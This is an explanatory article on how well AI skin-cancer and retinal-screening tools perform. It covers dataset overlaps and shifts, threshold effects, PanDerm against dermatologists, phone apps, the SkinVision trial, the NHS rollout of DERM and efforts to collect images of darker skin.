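Developers don't always remove the duplicates they find. *LENS-GRF* (2026), a paper on grading acne, describes identical files in the training and test parts of a public benchmark. The team left them in place so that its results would be comparable with earlier ones. The team found them by computing a hash, a short code that is the same for two files only if every byte matches, so a cropped or resized copy has a different hash. No two files in Fitzpatrick17k share a hash, so this check would have found none of its 1,402 duplicate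 pairs.

### Datasets that only look separate

Testing on a second dataset avoids these problems only if it has different sources from the training dataset. Based on their SkinMap audit, Gröger and colleagues warn that images from the 2017 ISIC challenge closely resemble those in the archive of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The resemblance doesn't prove that the datasets share patients, but it is a good reason to check whether they do before using one to test a model trained on the other.

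Abhishek and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the training sets for the 2016, 2017 and 2018 ISIC challenges on outlining lesions share 706 images, although the 2016 set has only 900. The independence of a test set seems to affect results. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites a meta-analysis in which automated systems generally did worse on independent test sets.

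### Harder images and unfamiliar diagnoses

The organisers of the 2019 ISIC challenge wanted a test closer to daily practice. They supplied training images of eight diagnoses from HAM10000 and a hospital in Barcelona, and 64 teams submitted 129 classifiers that used images alone. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) report that the best classifier had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on test images from HAM10000 and 58.8% on those from Barcelona. The mean AUC fell much less, from 0.981 to 0.907.

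Across all submissions, median balanced accuracy fell from 68% on HAM10000 to 49% on Barcelona's images of the eight trained diagnoses, and to 42% when the test also included untrained diagnoses. Most of the drop therefore occurred on diagnoses the models had been trained on. An unfamiliar hospital can't explain it, because Barcelona had also supplied training images, but its test images varied more in quality. Adding a ninth category with a score near zero multiplies balanced accuracy by 8/9, which would lower 49% to 44% and explain most of the further fall to 42%.

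Lesions without pigment were one weak point. On average, the 25 best classifiers recognised 71% of pigmented melanomas but 46% of unpigmented ones, and 83% of pigmented moles but 35% of unpigmented ones. HAM10000 was designed for pigmented lesions, so a test on it alone would give little information about performance on unpigmented ones.

The untrained category included scars, infections, harmless growths and inflammatory diseases such as eczema. The right answer for these images was "none of the eight", but the 25 best classifiers gave it only 11% of the time, no better than guessing among nine answers. They called 47% of the images malignant. Most of those errors were diagnoses of basal cell carcinoma, probably because it is pink, like many scars and rashes. The winning team had added its own training pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts, yet its classifier gave the right answer for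 only 1.6% of the untrained images.

Combalia and colleagues also gave test images to 18 dermatologists. When the classifiers had not been trained on a diagnosis, the dermatologists identified 26% of cases correctly and the classifiers 6%. On several diagnoses the classifiers had been trained on, the three best did better than the dermatologists, scoring 91% against 70% on basal cell carcinoma, for example. A benchmark limited to trained diagnoses therefore leaves out the cases on which the dermatologists had the clearest advantage.

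### The same diseases in a different mix

A model can also do worse in a new clinic because diseases it was trained to recognise occur at different rates there. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google model that chooses among 419 skin conditions based on up to six photographs and the patient's history. They counted an answer as correct if the model's top three diagnoses included the leading diagnosis from a panel of dermatologists.

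The model got 83% right on held-back cases from the sources used in training. On cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area, it got 74% right when clinicians had taken the photographs and 71% when patients had. Infections were more common in the Bay Area cases than in the training data, while moles and inflammatory diseases such as acne and eczema were less common.

The team then drew 500 cases from each Bay Area group so that the mix of conditions matched the training data. The model's accuracy rose to 84% on clinicians' photographs and 79% on patients' photographs. The resampled cases don't seem to have been easier in general, because the accuracy of the clinics' dermatologists changed by less than two points. The mix of conditions therefore probably accounts for most of the original drop. Adjusting the model's scores to the new mix, without retraining it, recovered 4 points on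 clinicians' photographs and 8 on patients'.

### Thresholds that fail while the AUC holds

In the test with surgical ink, false alarms more than tripled while the AUC fell only a little. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the AUC is not based on the scores' actual values, so a new camera that raised every score by the same amount would not change it.

Suppose a network's raw scores follow a bell curve for each type of lesion, with a mean of 0 for benign lesions, a mean of 2 for melanomas, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The AUC is then Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The developer sets the threshold at 1, halfway between the means. The table gives the results for a clinic with 20 melanomas and 980 benign lesions.

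| Change in every score | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed melanomas | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 84% | 84% | 3 | 155 |
| Up by 1 | 0.92 | 98% | 50% | 0 or 1 | 490 |
| Down by 1 | 0.92 | 50% | 98% | 10 | 22 |

The AUC alone cannot distinguish a clinic that misses half its melanomas from one that sends half its benign lesions for biopsy.

Real shifts usually lower the AUC as well, but error rates at a fixed threshold can worsen much more. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* describes a network for capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera that photographs the gut. On images from new cases, its AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.922, which is still high. But at the same threshold of 0.5, the share of normal images it wrongly flagged rose from 1.3% to 24.0%.

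In breast screening too, the right threshold depends on the X-ray machine and the patients. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each of three types of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* found that setting the threshold on a mix of younger women with cancer and older women without it could increase the false-positive rate by 95% to 160%. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google ran its mammography system at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect care, and the scores had shifted enough to require a new threshold.

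Prevalence changes what a score means even if the images look the same. If a network's scores are correct probabilities for a set in which a share π of lesions are melanomas, the correction for a clinic with a share π′ is

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

In a set with equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions, a score of 0.6 means the odds of melanoma are 1.5. In a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, the odds become 1.5 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.031, a probability of 3%. A doctor might still reasonably biopsy at 3%, but shouldn't tell the patient that the chance of cancer is 60%.

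Some performance measures also change with prevalence. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which examined 30 medical image tasks, gives the example of a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Its Matthews correlation, a summary measure with a perfect score of 1, falls from 0.70 when half the cases are malignant to 0.56 when a tenth are, although its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

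The odds formula assumes that melanomas and benign lesions look the same in both places. This often fails, because a clinic with a different prevalence usually also sees a different selection of lesions. The PROVE-AI study, *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, tested the classifier that had won the 2020 ISIC challenge against more than 3,000 teams, with an AUC of 0.949. If its scores followed bell curves like those above, that AUC would imply a specificity of about 68% at a sensitivity of 96.8%. Pham and colleagues report that on 603 lesions from new patients, its preset threshold gave that sensitivity but a specificity of only 37.4%. The threshold served its main purpose of catching melanomas, but the benign lesions were evidently harder to recognize as benign than those in the challenge.

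### A more realistic test of PanDerm

*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the PanDerm model outperformed clinicians by 10.2% at detecting early melanoma from images taken over time. In June 2026, Anriot, Yan and colleagues published a harder comparison, *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, which used 1,117 cases from a test that dermatologists had developed to assess their students. Luc Thomas, its senior author, told HMP Global Learning Network that most earlier contests had been "kind of unfair to human beings" because they did not resemble a real consultation (*Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*).

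The cases included rare tumours, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, and many harmless lesions that resemble cancer. Each case had a dermoscopic image, an ordinary photograph and information about the patient and the lesion's history. The 652 physicians completed 1,092 rounds of 100 cases, choosing among nine diagnostic categories.

| Reader | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
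| All physicians, on average | 65.9% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient information | 66.3% |

PanDerm, given only dermoscopic images, did better than the average physician and scored within two percentage points of the experts. The gap between PanDerm and the convolutional networks was much larger, so older results for such networks are a poor guide to what current models can do.

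PanDerm did best on the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, against 0.65 for the physicians, and it correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions, against their 65%, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. Mistaking a Merkel cell carcinoma for a basal cell carcinoma is a wrong diagnosis, but it still correctly classifies the lesion as malignant. PanDerm could therefore separate benign from malignant lesions well and still score lower on the specific diagnosis by confusing one cancer, or one benign growth, with another.

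Physicians' caution may also have contributed. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, writes that physicians accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) adds that they had higher sensitivity than the AI. The most experienced physicians did, but physicians as a whole did not, according to the averages. Balanced accuracy on a two-way question is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so the figures imply a sensitivity of about 70% for PanDerm and 65% for physicians. PanDerm's lead also came at a threshold at which it missed about three in ten cancers, which few clinics would accept.

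The test still differed from clinical practice. It included rare tumours by design, so it reflected the variety of lesions that dermatologists see but not how often they see each one. The physicians were mostly French, the patients were largely of European origin, and few patients had dark skin.

Surprisingly, PanDerm's accuracy fell by about six points when it also received photographs and patient information. Anriot and colleagues think the likely cause is dataset shift, because PanDerm had learned from close-up photographs, while those in the test were taken from further away and showed more of the surroundings. An unfamiliar image can mislead a model that has learned to combine two images, even when the other image is clear. In the 2019 ISIC challenge, by contrast, classifiers that also used age, sex and the lesion's location averaged 56%, against 50% for those using images alone, though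 fewer teams entered the part that allowed this extra information. Extra information can evidently help when it has the same form as in training. Anriot and colleagues added the photographs and the patient information together, so it's unclear which of the two lowered PanDerm's accuracy. Running PanDerm again with cropped photographs, and then with the patient information alone, would help to identify the cause.

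## What happens when the systems are used on patients?

PanDerm's mistakes in its test against physicians harmed nobody, because the cases came from an archive. In real use, harm depends on what people do with the answer. Someone who is told that a melanoma is harmless may not see a doctor, and someone who is told that a harmless mole is dangerous may have it removed unnecessarily. Researchers have to follow patients to count these harms. Testing a tool on images gives only an estimate of the risk, but much of the evidence on tools already in use comes from such tests.

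### Ten apps and 20 melanomas

In December 2026, Murad Alam and colleagues at Northwestern University published a test of ten downloadable phone apps that claim to recognise skin cancer in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The team uploaded photographs of 110 benign lesions and 83 precancerous or cancerous ones, including 20 melanomas, according to International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* (2026). Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis. No app met both of the team's targets, which were to flag at least 90% of the concerning lesions and clear at least 80% of the benign ones.

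The exact ranges appear in a Russian report by Гоменюк (2026), *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*.

| | Lowest of the ten apps | Highest of the ten apps |
|---|---|---|
| Precancerous and cancerous lesions flagged | 42.2% | 96.4% |
| Melanomas flagged | 0% | 100% |
| Benign lesions cleared | 0% | 80% |

No single app had all the high scores. Two apps caught every melanoma, but they cleared at most 15% of the benign lesions.

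A sample of 20 melanomas is too small to rank the apps precisely, but it is large enough to show that the worst one performs badly. An app with a true sensitivity of *s* has a (1 − *s*)²⁰ chance of missing all 20, which is only about 2% when *s* is 17%. The app that missed every melanoma is therefore very unlikely to catch even one in five. By the same reasoning, an app that caught all 20 might still miss about one in six.

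The apps could perform worse or better at home than in this test. Trained clinic staff took the photographs, probably in better light than most people have at home, so the apps may miss more cancers in users' own photographs. But the benign lesions in the test had all looked suspicious enough to biopsy. Most people photograph ordinary moles, which the apps might more often correctly classify as benign.

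At SLICE-3D's rate of one cancer in a thousand lesions, even an app that met both targets would flag about 200 benign lesions for every cancer present. People who photograph only spots that worry them would get fewer false alarms per cancer, though probably still many.

It is unclear how much the apps' training data contributed to these results. The team did not name the apps, so outsiders can't look up what their developers trained them on. Apps that flag nearly everything may have a very low threshold, or they may be unable to tell the lesions apart. Each app's AUC would help distinguish these explanations, but an app that returns only a verdict doesn't provide the scores needed to calculate it. The app that missed every melanoma may have been trained on few melanomas, or it may just have a high threshold. The test also included few patients with darker skin, so it provides little evidence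 on whether the apps are wrong more often for them.

The study measured the apps' accuracy, and no patient acted on their answers. The market also changes quickly. Six of the 16 apps that first qualified for the test had disappeared by April 2026. An earlier review, *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, warned that poorly performing apps could do harm. It called for studies of people who would actually use the apps, covering both lesions that are referred to a doctor and lesions that are not.

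### SkinVision in a randomised trial

The SkinVision app uses a convolutional network to rate a photographed lesion as low, medium or high risk, with dermatologists available for support. A large Dutch insurer offered it free to 2.2 million adults in 2019. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, compared 18,960 people who used it with 56,880 similar people who did not. Over a year, 6.0% of users and 4.6% of non-users had an insurance claim for a cancerous or precancerous lesion. The figures for benign growths were 5.9% and 1.7%.

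People who download a skin cancer app may already be worried about a spot, so they might have gone to the doctor anyway. To avoid this bias, the same research group ran a randomised trial, the SPOT study. They invited about 226,000 adults insured with another company, DSW, and 19,009 agreed to take part. The team randomly chose three-fifths of them to get free access to SkinVision for a year and told the rest to see their family doctor about any lesion that worried them. According to the trial's entry on Onderzoek met mensen, a Dutch register of medical research, the team took diagnoses from the national pathology database and visits from insurance claims.

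MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* and the preprint *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* give the results after 12 months.

| | Offered the app | Not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Any skin cancer | 2.66% | 2.27% |
| Precancerous lesion | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| Claim for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Average cost of skin care | €63 | €47 |

Chance could explain the differences in the first three rows, but not those in the last two. The app group also had more surgery. For every 1,000 people offered the app, about 13 more had a claim for a benign lesion, and the insurer spent about €16,000 more. These effects were measured in patients rather than estimated from the app's accuracy. However, a visit about a harmless mole is a small harm, and some people may have welcomed it.

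It is less clear whether the app found more cancer. The best estimate is that four more people per 1,000 were diagnosed with skin cancer, with a 95% interval from about one fewer to eight or nine more. If that estimate is right, the insurer paid about €4,000 for each extra diagnosis, and some of those cancers might never have caused harm.

The trial was far too small to draw conclusions about melanoma. The percentages correspond to about 30 melanomas with the app and 24 without it. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.16 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both a fall of two-thirds and a rise of a third.

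Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, said her team were "a bit flabbergasted" not to find more cancers in the app group. Their explanation is that joining the trial also changed how the comparison group behaved, because its members had just read about a study of skin cancer and been told to see a doctor about anything suspicious. To support this, they point out that 6.7% of all participants were diagnosed with a cancerous or precancerous lesion, compared with 2.4% of the people who had not responded to the invitation. But people with a suspicious spot would also have been more likely to sign up, which would produce the same pattern even if the trial changed no one's behaviour.

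In the earlier comparison, the app's users had claims for benign lesions about 3.5 times as often as other people. In the randomised trial, people offered the app had them 1.5 times as often. The ratio was lower in the trial partly because randomisation removed the bias from worried people choosing to use the app, and partly because the trial counted everyone who was offered the app, including those who never opened it. If only half of them used it, the effect on users would be about twice the measured effect.

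Longer follow-up will add more cancer cases to the data but make the app's effect harder to measure, because the comparison group also got the app for the second year. The team will then follow everyone for two more years, so the later results will compare early access with late access. Participants knew which group they were in. DSW and SkinVision paid for the trial, although the investigators designed it.

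A low-risk rating can also do harm by delaying diagnosis, but how often this happens has only been estimated. Wakkee's team asked 50 patients who wanted to see their doctor about a lesion what they would do if the SkinVision app rated it low risk, and half said they would stay at home. In four earlier studies, the app's sensitivity ranged from 57% to 87%, so it would miss between 13 and 43 of every 100 cancers. If half of the patients with missed cancers stayed at home, diagnosis would be delayed for between 6 and 22 of every 100 cancers. Stated intentions are weak evidence, and the team is now studying what patients actually do.

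Benign visits could have risen even if the training data had no particular flaw. The four studies put SkinVision's specificity between 27% and 83%, and at any value in that range, most alarms will be false when nearly all the lesions are benign. Better data might raise the specificity, particularly if the current training set has too few ordinary moles, but the trial can't show whether this is the problem. The trial also provides little evidence about dark skin. European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input* describes a survey within a Dutch randomised trial, apparently this one, in which 95.4% of respondents called their skin light.

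### What DERM's 99.5% and 98% measure

SkinVision's users decide for themselves whether to see a doctor. In England, DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, is used on patients whose family doctor suspects skin cancer and has urgently referred them to a hospital. Staff take a dermoscopic image of the lesion, and DERM returns a suspected diagnosis. If DERM rates the lesion benign, the hospital can discharge the patient without having a dermatologist look at it.

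Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that all 18 NHS trusts (public hospital organisations) in South East England, a region of about 9 million people, were to start using DERM from autumn 2026. Across England, 25 trusts already used it. The company says DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients. It also says, based on its own monitoring, that DERM rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time and finds about 98% of skin cancers.

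The two percentages describe different groups of lesions. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a conference poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues on a device with DERM's certification, gives a negative predictive value of 99.5% for all skin cancers, which means that about 5 of every 1,000 lesions the system clears are cancerous. The 98% is the sensitivity, which means that the system misses about 20 of every 1,000 skin cancers.

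Most referred patients don't have cancer, so the number of misses per 1,000 patients is much smaller than the number per 1,000 cancers. NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group in south-east England, reports that 6% of urgent referrals prove to be skin cancer. At that rate, 60 of 1,000 patients would have cancer, and a system with a sensitivity of 98% would miss an average of 1.2 of them.

The low prevalence also makes 99.5% less impressive than it sounds, because 94% of patients discharged at random would not have cancer. DERM still cuts the share of discharged patients who have cancer twelvefold, from 6% to about 0.5%.

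Skin Analytics expects the South East to save about 27,000 appointments a year. If each saved appointment means one discharged patient, and 0.5% of those patients have skin cancer, about 135 people a year would be sent home with the disease. The poster's 99.9% figure for melanoma implies that about 27 of them would have melanoma. These estimates rely on the company's own accuracy figures. Nobody has counted such patients in the South East, where the rollout has only just begun.

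Dermatologists miss cancers too. Stanciuc cites a 2024 report by the consultancy Edge Health, written for an NHS programme, in which dermatologists who saw patients in person were right 98.9% of the time when they ruled out melanoma, and DERM was right 99.8% of the time. The report compared them at a similar rate of disease, but the comparison still isn't entirely fair. Skin Analytics expects DERM to discharge up to a third of patients, presumably those with the most obviously harmless lesions, and dermatologists have to judge the rest. Clearing only the easy cases will give DERM a higher negative predictive value than if it also had to clear the hard ones, as dermatologists do.

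### Checking a system that sends patients home

A hospital learns of a missed cancer only if someone examines the lesion again, and when the system discharges patients on its own, no dermatologist does so. Suppose 60 patients have cancer and the system flags 58 of them, a true sensitivity of 96.7%. If the other two don't return while the company is collecting data, its records will include only the 58 cancers the system caught, and the measured sensitivity will be 100%.

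The first large report on DERM in use, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023), relied partly on such returns. It covered 1,150 confirmed cancers, including 249 melanomas. The newer of two versions of DERM referred every skin cancer, and no patient DERM had discharged was known to have come back with cancer in the same lesion. This is reassuring about fast-growing cancers, but a patient with a slow-growing one may not come back for years, and may then go to another hospital.

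Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), three clinicians and researchers from outside the company, published a critical commentary. The company's team replied in *Response* that the criticisms of bias were partly correct about attrition, the loss of patients before their outcome is known. The company's data covered 14,500 patients but only 8,500 lesions with a final diagnosis. The team argued that this did not substantially undermine its findings, and that the results in a later report on about 30,000 lesions still met its targets, which include a sensitivity of at least 95% for melanoma. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias if hospitals keep losing track of the same kind of patient.

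A hospital in North West England did a more independent check of DERM during its first three months of using the system. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for the dermatologists who saw the patients. These rates and their margins of error are consistent with about 148 cancers, of which DERM detected 141 and the dermatologists 131. Only 46.5% of DERM's positive results were correct, compared with 62.1% of the dermatologists'.

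At a sensitivity of 95.3%, DERM would miss 47 of every 1,000 cancers instead of 20, or about three per 1,000 referred patients. The 95% interval, 90.5% to 98.1%, just includes the company's figure of 98%. The comparison with dermatologists needs care because the study confirmed cancers by histopathology, so a doctor must have had tissue removed even from the lesions that the dermatologist had labelled benign. A dermatologist who writes "probably benign" can still order a biopsy, but a patient discharged on DERM's answer does not get one.

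Hospitals could measure how many cancers DERM misses directly by having dermatologists review a random sample of the lesions it clears. If 0.5% of these are cancers, estimating that share to within 0.2 percentage points requires about 4,800 lesions (3.84 × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.002²), which is less than a fifth of the South East's expected discharges in one year. The dermatologists would also need to see the patients or follow them up, because some cancers look harmless to experts too.

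### NICE's conditional approval and dark skin

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, changed its position on DERM within a year. Its August 2024 draft, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, called for more research before the NHS used DERM or a competitor, Moleanalyzer pro. Its final guidance of May 2025, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, allowed hospitals to use DERM. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes the approval as conditional and lasting three years, while hospitals gather evidence on whether DERM works and is worth its cost. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

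NICE was cautious about the evidence, writing in a passage quoted in Skin Analytics' *NICE Resource Impact Tool* that DERM "may be able to" identify cancers about as accurately as dermatologists do, and that it could halve the number of urgent referrals that reach them. The best-supported benefit is that it saves dermatologists' time. Patients with cancer could also wait less if fewer people with harmless moles were ahead of them, though shorter waits would not in themselves show that fewer patients die.

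The results for dark skin are too sparse to support autonomous use. In *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, Daly, the company's chief executive, says that under NICE's guidance a dermatologist should review patients with skin types V and VI after DERM has assessed them. NHS England asks for this second read for people with black or brown skin, because there is little evidence on DERM's accuracy for them. It also advises new sites to consider starting with a second read for everyone.

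The gap in the data affects care here, although nobody has shown that DERM misses more cancers on dark skin. The second read protects these patients from an untested system, but they can't be discharged as quickly as patients with light skin. The second read also produces the missing evidence, because a dermatologist looks at every lesion, including the ones that DERM clears.

That evidence will accumulate slowly. If 27,000 discharges are a third of the South East's urgent referrals, the region has about 81,000 referrals a year. If 4% of these patients have skin of types V or VI and 1% of those have cancer (both figures are guesses), the region would see about 32 such cancers a year. It would need more than four years to reach the 138 required to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. NICE's conditional approval lasts three years, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

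DERM's training also limits the diagnoses it can give. According to *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a British study, the device was trained on the most common kinds of lesion and returns one of a few diagnoses, such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or "benign". Rare cancers are not on that list, so a patient who has one is safe only if DERM classifies it as a common cancer. The 2023 report included 19 rare cancers, too few to show how often this happens.

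### Doctors who see a model's answer

In most clinics, a doctor would see the model's suggestion and then decide. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries. They used 364 images of 46 diseases, most showing one of eight conditions, including eczema, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma that can look like a rash. Each doctor saw ten images online and named up to four possible diagnoses for each, then assessed further images with a model's help.

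Without help, the dermatologists were right about 38% of the images and the generalists about 19%. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. MIT News' *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease when looking at images* reports that the dermatologists were also less likely to order a biopsy for the lymphoma when it was on dark skin. Like the dermatologists who judged the DDI images, both groups saw only pictures, so their low scores don't measure performance in a clinic.

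Groh's team trained the model on about 30,000 images, and it was right about 47% of the time. They also artificially raised a second version's accuracy to 84% to see how doctors would respond to a better tool. Each version was as accurate on dark skin as on light skin. With the better one, the dermatologists' accuracy rose to as much as 60% and the generalists' to 47%. The doctors seldom adopted a wrong suggestion. The dermatologists improved about equally on light and dark skin, but the generalists improved more on light skin, which widened the gap between their accuracy on light and dark skin.

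Unequal accuracy in the model can't explain this, because the model had no such gap. A simple calculation helps to locate the cause. Let *a* be a doctor's accuracy without help, *m* the chance that the model is right when the doctor is wrong, and *u* the chance that the doctor then accepts its answer. If doctors never abandon a correct answer of their own, their accuracy with help is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *m* × *u*

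Take a generalist who is right 20% of the time on light skin and 16% on dark skin, with a model that is right 47% of the time on both. If the generalist accepts 60% of its useful suggestions on both, accuracy rises to 43% and 40%, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3. If the generalist accepts 60% on light skin but 50% on dark skin, accuracy rises to 43% and 36%, and the gap grows to 7 points. (The acceptance rates are invented.)

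The generalists may therefore have made less use of correct suggestions on dark skin. Matthew Groh similarly thinks that generalists know less about how diseases look on different skin tones, so they can't tell whether to rule out the disease the model suggests. Alternatively, the model may have been wrong more often on the dark-skin images that the generalists found hard, even though its overall accuracy was equal.

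This was a simulation with stored pictures, so it measured diagnoses and not harm to patients. A model that was equally accurate on light and dark skin raised the generalists' accuracy on dark skin, but raised it more on light skin. Removing the gap would therefore require changing doctors' training, which also relies on pictures of mostly light skin, as well as collecting more images.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

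Google's system for diabetic retinopathy failed in a way that its accuracy tests could not have revealed. In Thailand, nurses photograph the eyes of people with diabetes and send the pictures to a specialist. Patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result, which Google's model could give in minutes. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2019) had tested the model on 25,326 pictures from the national screening programme. It detected 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders. However, the test included only pictures clear enough to grade.

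For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede and colleagues watched nurses use the model in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them. The model did not grade pictures below a set quality, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 pictures. Pupils widen in the dark, which makes the back of the eye easier to photograph, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken.

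If a patient needs a usable picture of each eye, more than 21% of patients will lack at least one. The share would be 1 − 0.79², or 38%, if the two pictures failed independently. They probably don't, because a dim room or cloudy lens can spoil both, so the true share probably lies between 21% and 38%.

Under the study's rules, patients whose pictures the model rejected had to see a specialist, which sometimes meant travelling to a distant town and missing a day's work. Nurses were frustrated when the model rejected a picture that looked healthy to them, and some advised patients not to join the study. Slow internet connections also caused delays. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100.

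These measured burdens on patients and nurses came from a safety feature, the model's rejection of blurred pictures. A model that graded those pictures anyway would have sent fewer people on needless journeys but probably missed more disease. The problem arose because the pictures nurses could take in a busy clinic differed from those used to test the model. Google's team then changed the rules so that a specialist first reviewed each rejected picture along with the patient's records, and referred only patients who needed it.

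Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later reported better results from 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai sites. The model caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retinal specialists who checked the same pictures, with almost the same specificity. Still, 31.5% of the patients had to be referred, some for disease or poor vision and others because their pictures could not be graded.

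In India, where the same system had screened more than 600,000 people, Brant and colleagues (2025) had experts re-grade the pictures of a random sample of about 1% of patients. The model had caught about 97% of the severe cases. DERM's discharged patients would need a similar check, because this sample included people the model had cleared. Neither study recorded whether fewer people lost their sight, which also depends on whether referred patients reach a specialist and get treatment in time.

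## Can the gaps be repaired, and by what means?

The surest way to fill the gaps is to photograph the kinds of patients missing from the datasets. That is slow, so developers have also tried training models jointly across hospitals, giving rare images more weight, generating artificial images and switching to larger models. They can also set a model to withhold a diagnosis when an image differs too much from those it was trained on.

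### Photographing the missing patients

Many African countries have fewer than one dermatologist per million people. *PASSION for Dermatology* (Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset meant for training remote-diagnosis tools for such places. From 2020 to 2023, dermatologists in Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania used ordinary phones to photograph patients who had given informed consent. They based their diagnoses on examination and follow-up. Software then searched for duplicates and wrong labels, and experts who had not collected the images checked what it found.

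PASSION has 4,901 images of 1,653 patients with skin types III to VI. About 89% of the patients had eczema, a fungal infection or scabies. The team fine-tuned a standard network on four-fifths of the patients and tested it on the rest. Its balanced accuracy across four categories (those three diseases and "other") was 0.70, compared with 0.25 for guessing. It scored 0.72 on skin type III, 0.66 on IV, 0.70 on V and 0.73 on VI. The type VI score is uncertain by about 0.09 because it comes from only 88 images, but there is no sign that the network did worse on the darkest skin. It might do better on types I and II, but the test couldn't measure this because PASSION doesn't include them.

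Including dark skin in the training set was not enough by itself, because scores also depended on which collection centres and age groups the images came from. Networks trained on images from two of the three centres (counting Malawi and Tanzania as one) scored 0.61 on a test set from all three, while networks trained on the same number of images from all three scored 0.68. A network trained only on patients over 16 scored 0.43, compared with 0.68 for one trained on all ages.

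PASSION may also contain a shortcut. Fungal infections make up 60% of the cases from Guinea but 30% of those from Madagascar, and most of the Guinean patients have type VI skin. A network could therefore learn to treat very dark skin, or the phones used in Guinea, as a sign of fungal infection. Because the project concentrated on common diseases, it also does little to relieve the shortage of images of melanoma on dark skin.

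SkinMap, developed by Gröger and colleagues, can help developers decide what to photograph next. The team searched its embeddings for holes, regions that have images all around them but almost none inside. Pictures of nail disease surrounded the most prominent hole. The team's priorities for new images include nail disorders, children's skin diseases (especially on dark skin) and healthy skin of types V and VI.

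Developers shouldn't simply collect whatever is scarce on the map, because its sparsest regions often held pictures that were heavily obscured or unrelated to skin. The map also shows a hole only where there are images around it, so it misses gaps where no dataset has even a related picture. Clinics' records of their patients' diseases would fill in some of what the map leaves out.

### Training together without pooling images

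Some of the missing pictures already exist in hospitals that can't or won't release them. Federated learning lets these hospitals train one model while each keeps its own images. A coordinator sends every hospital the same starting network. Each hospital trains it on its own images for a while and sends back the changed weights, and the coordinator averages them:

*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is hospital *k*'s version of a weight, *n*ₖ is the number of images at that hospital, and *n* is the total across all hospitals. The coordinator sends out the average, and the cycle repeats many times.

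In a 2024 study of melanoma diagnosis from tissue slides, Haggenmüller and colleagues compared federated training, in which each hospital keeps its own slides, with ordinary training on pooled slides from German hospitals. On slides held back from training at the participating hospitals, the federated model had an AUC of 0.86 and the pooled model 0.90. On slides from a hospital that took no part in training, the federated model had an AUC of 0.91 and the pooled model 0.90. The hospitals therefore lost little diagnostic performance by keeping their slides, but the study did not test whether federated training helps under-represented patients.

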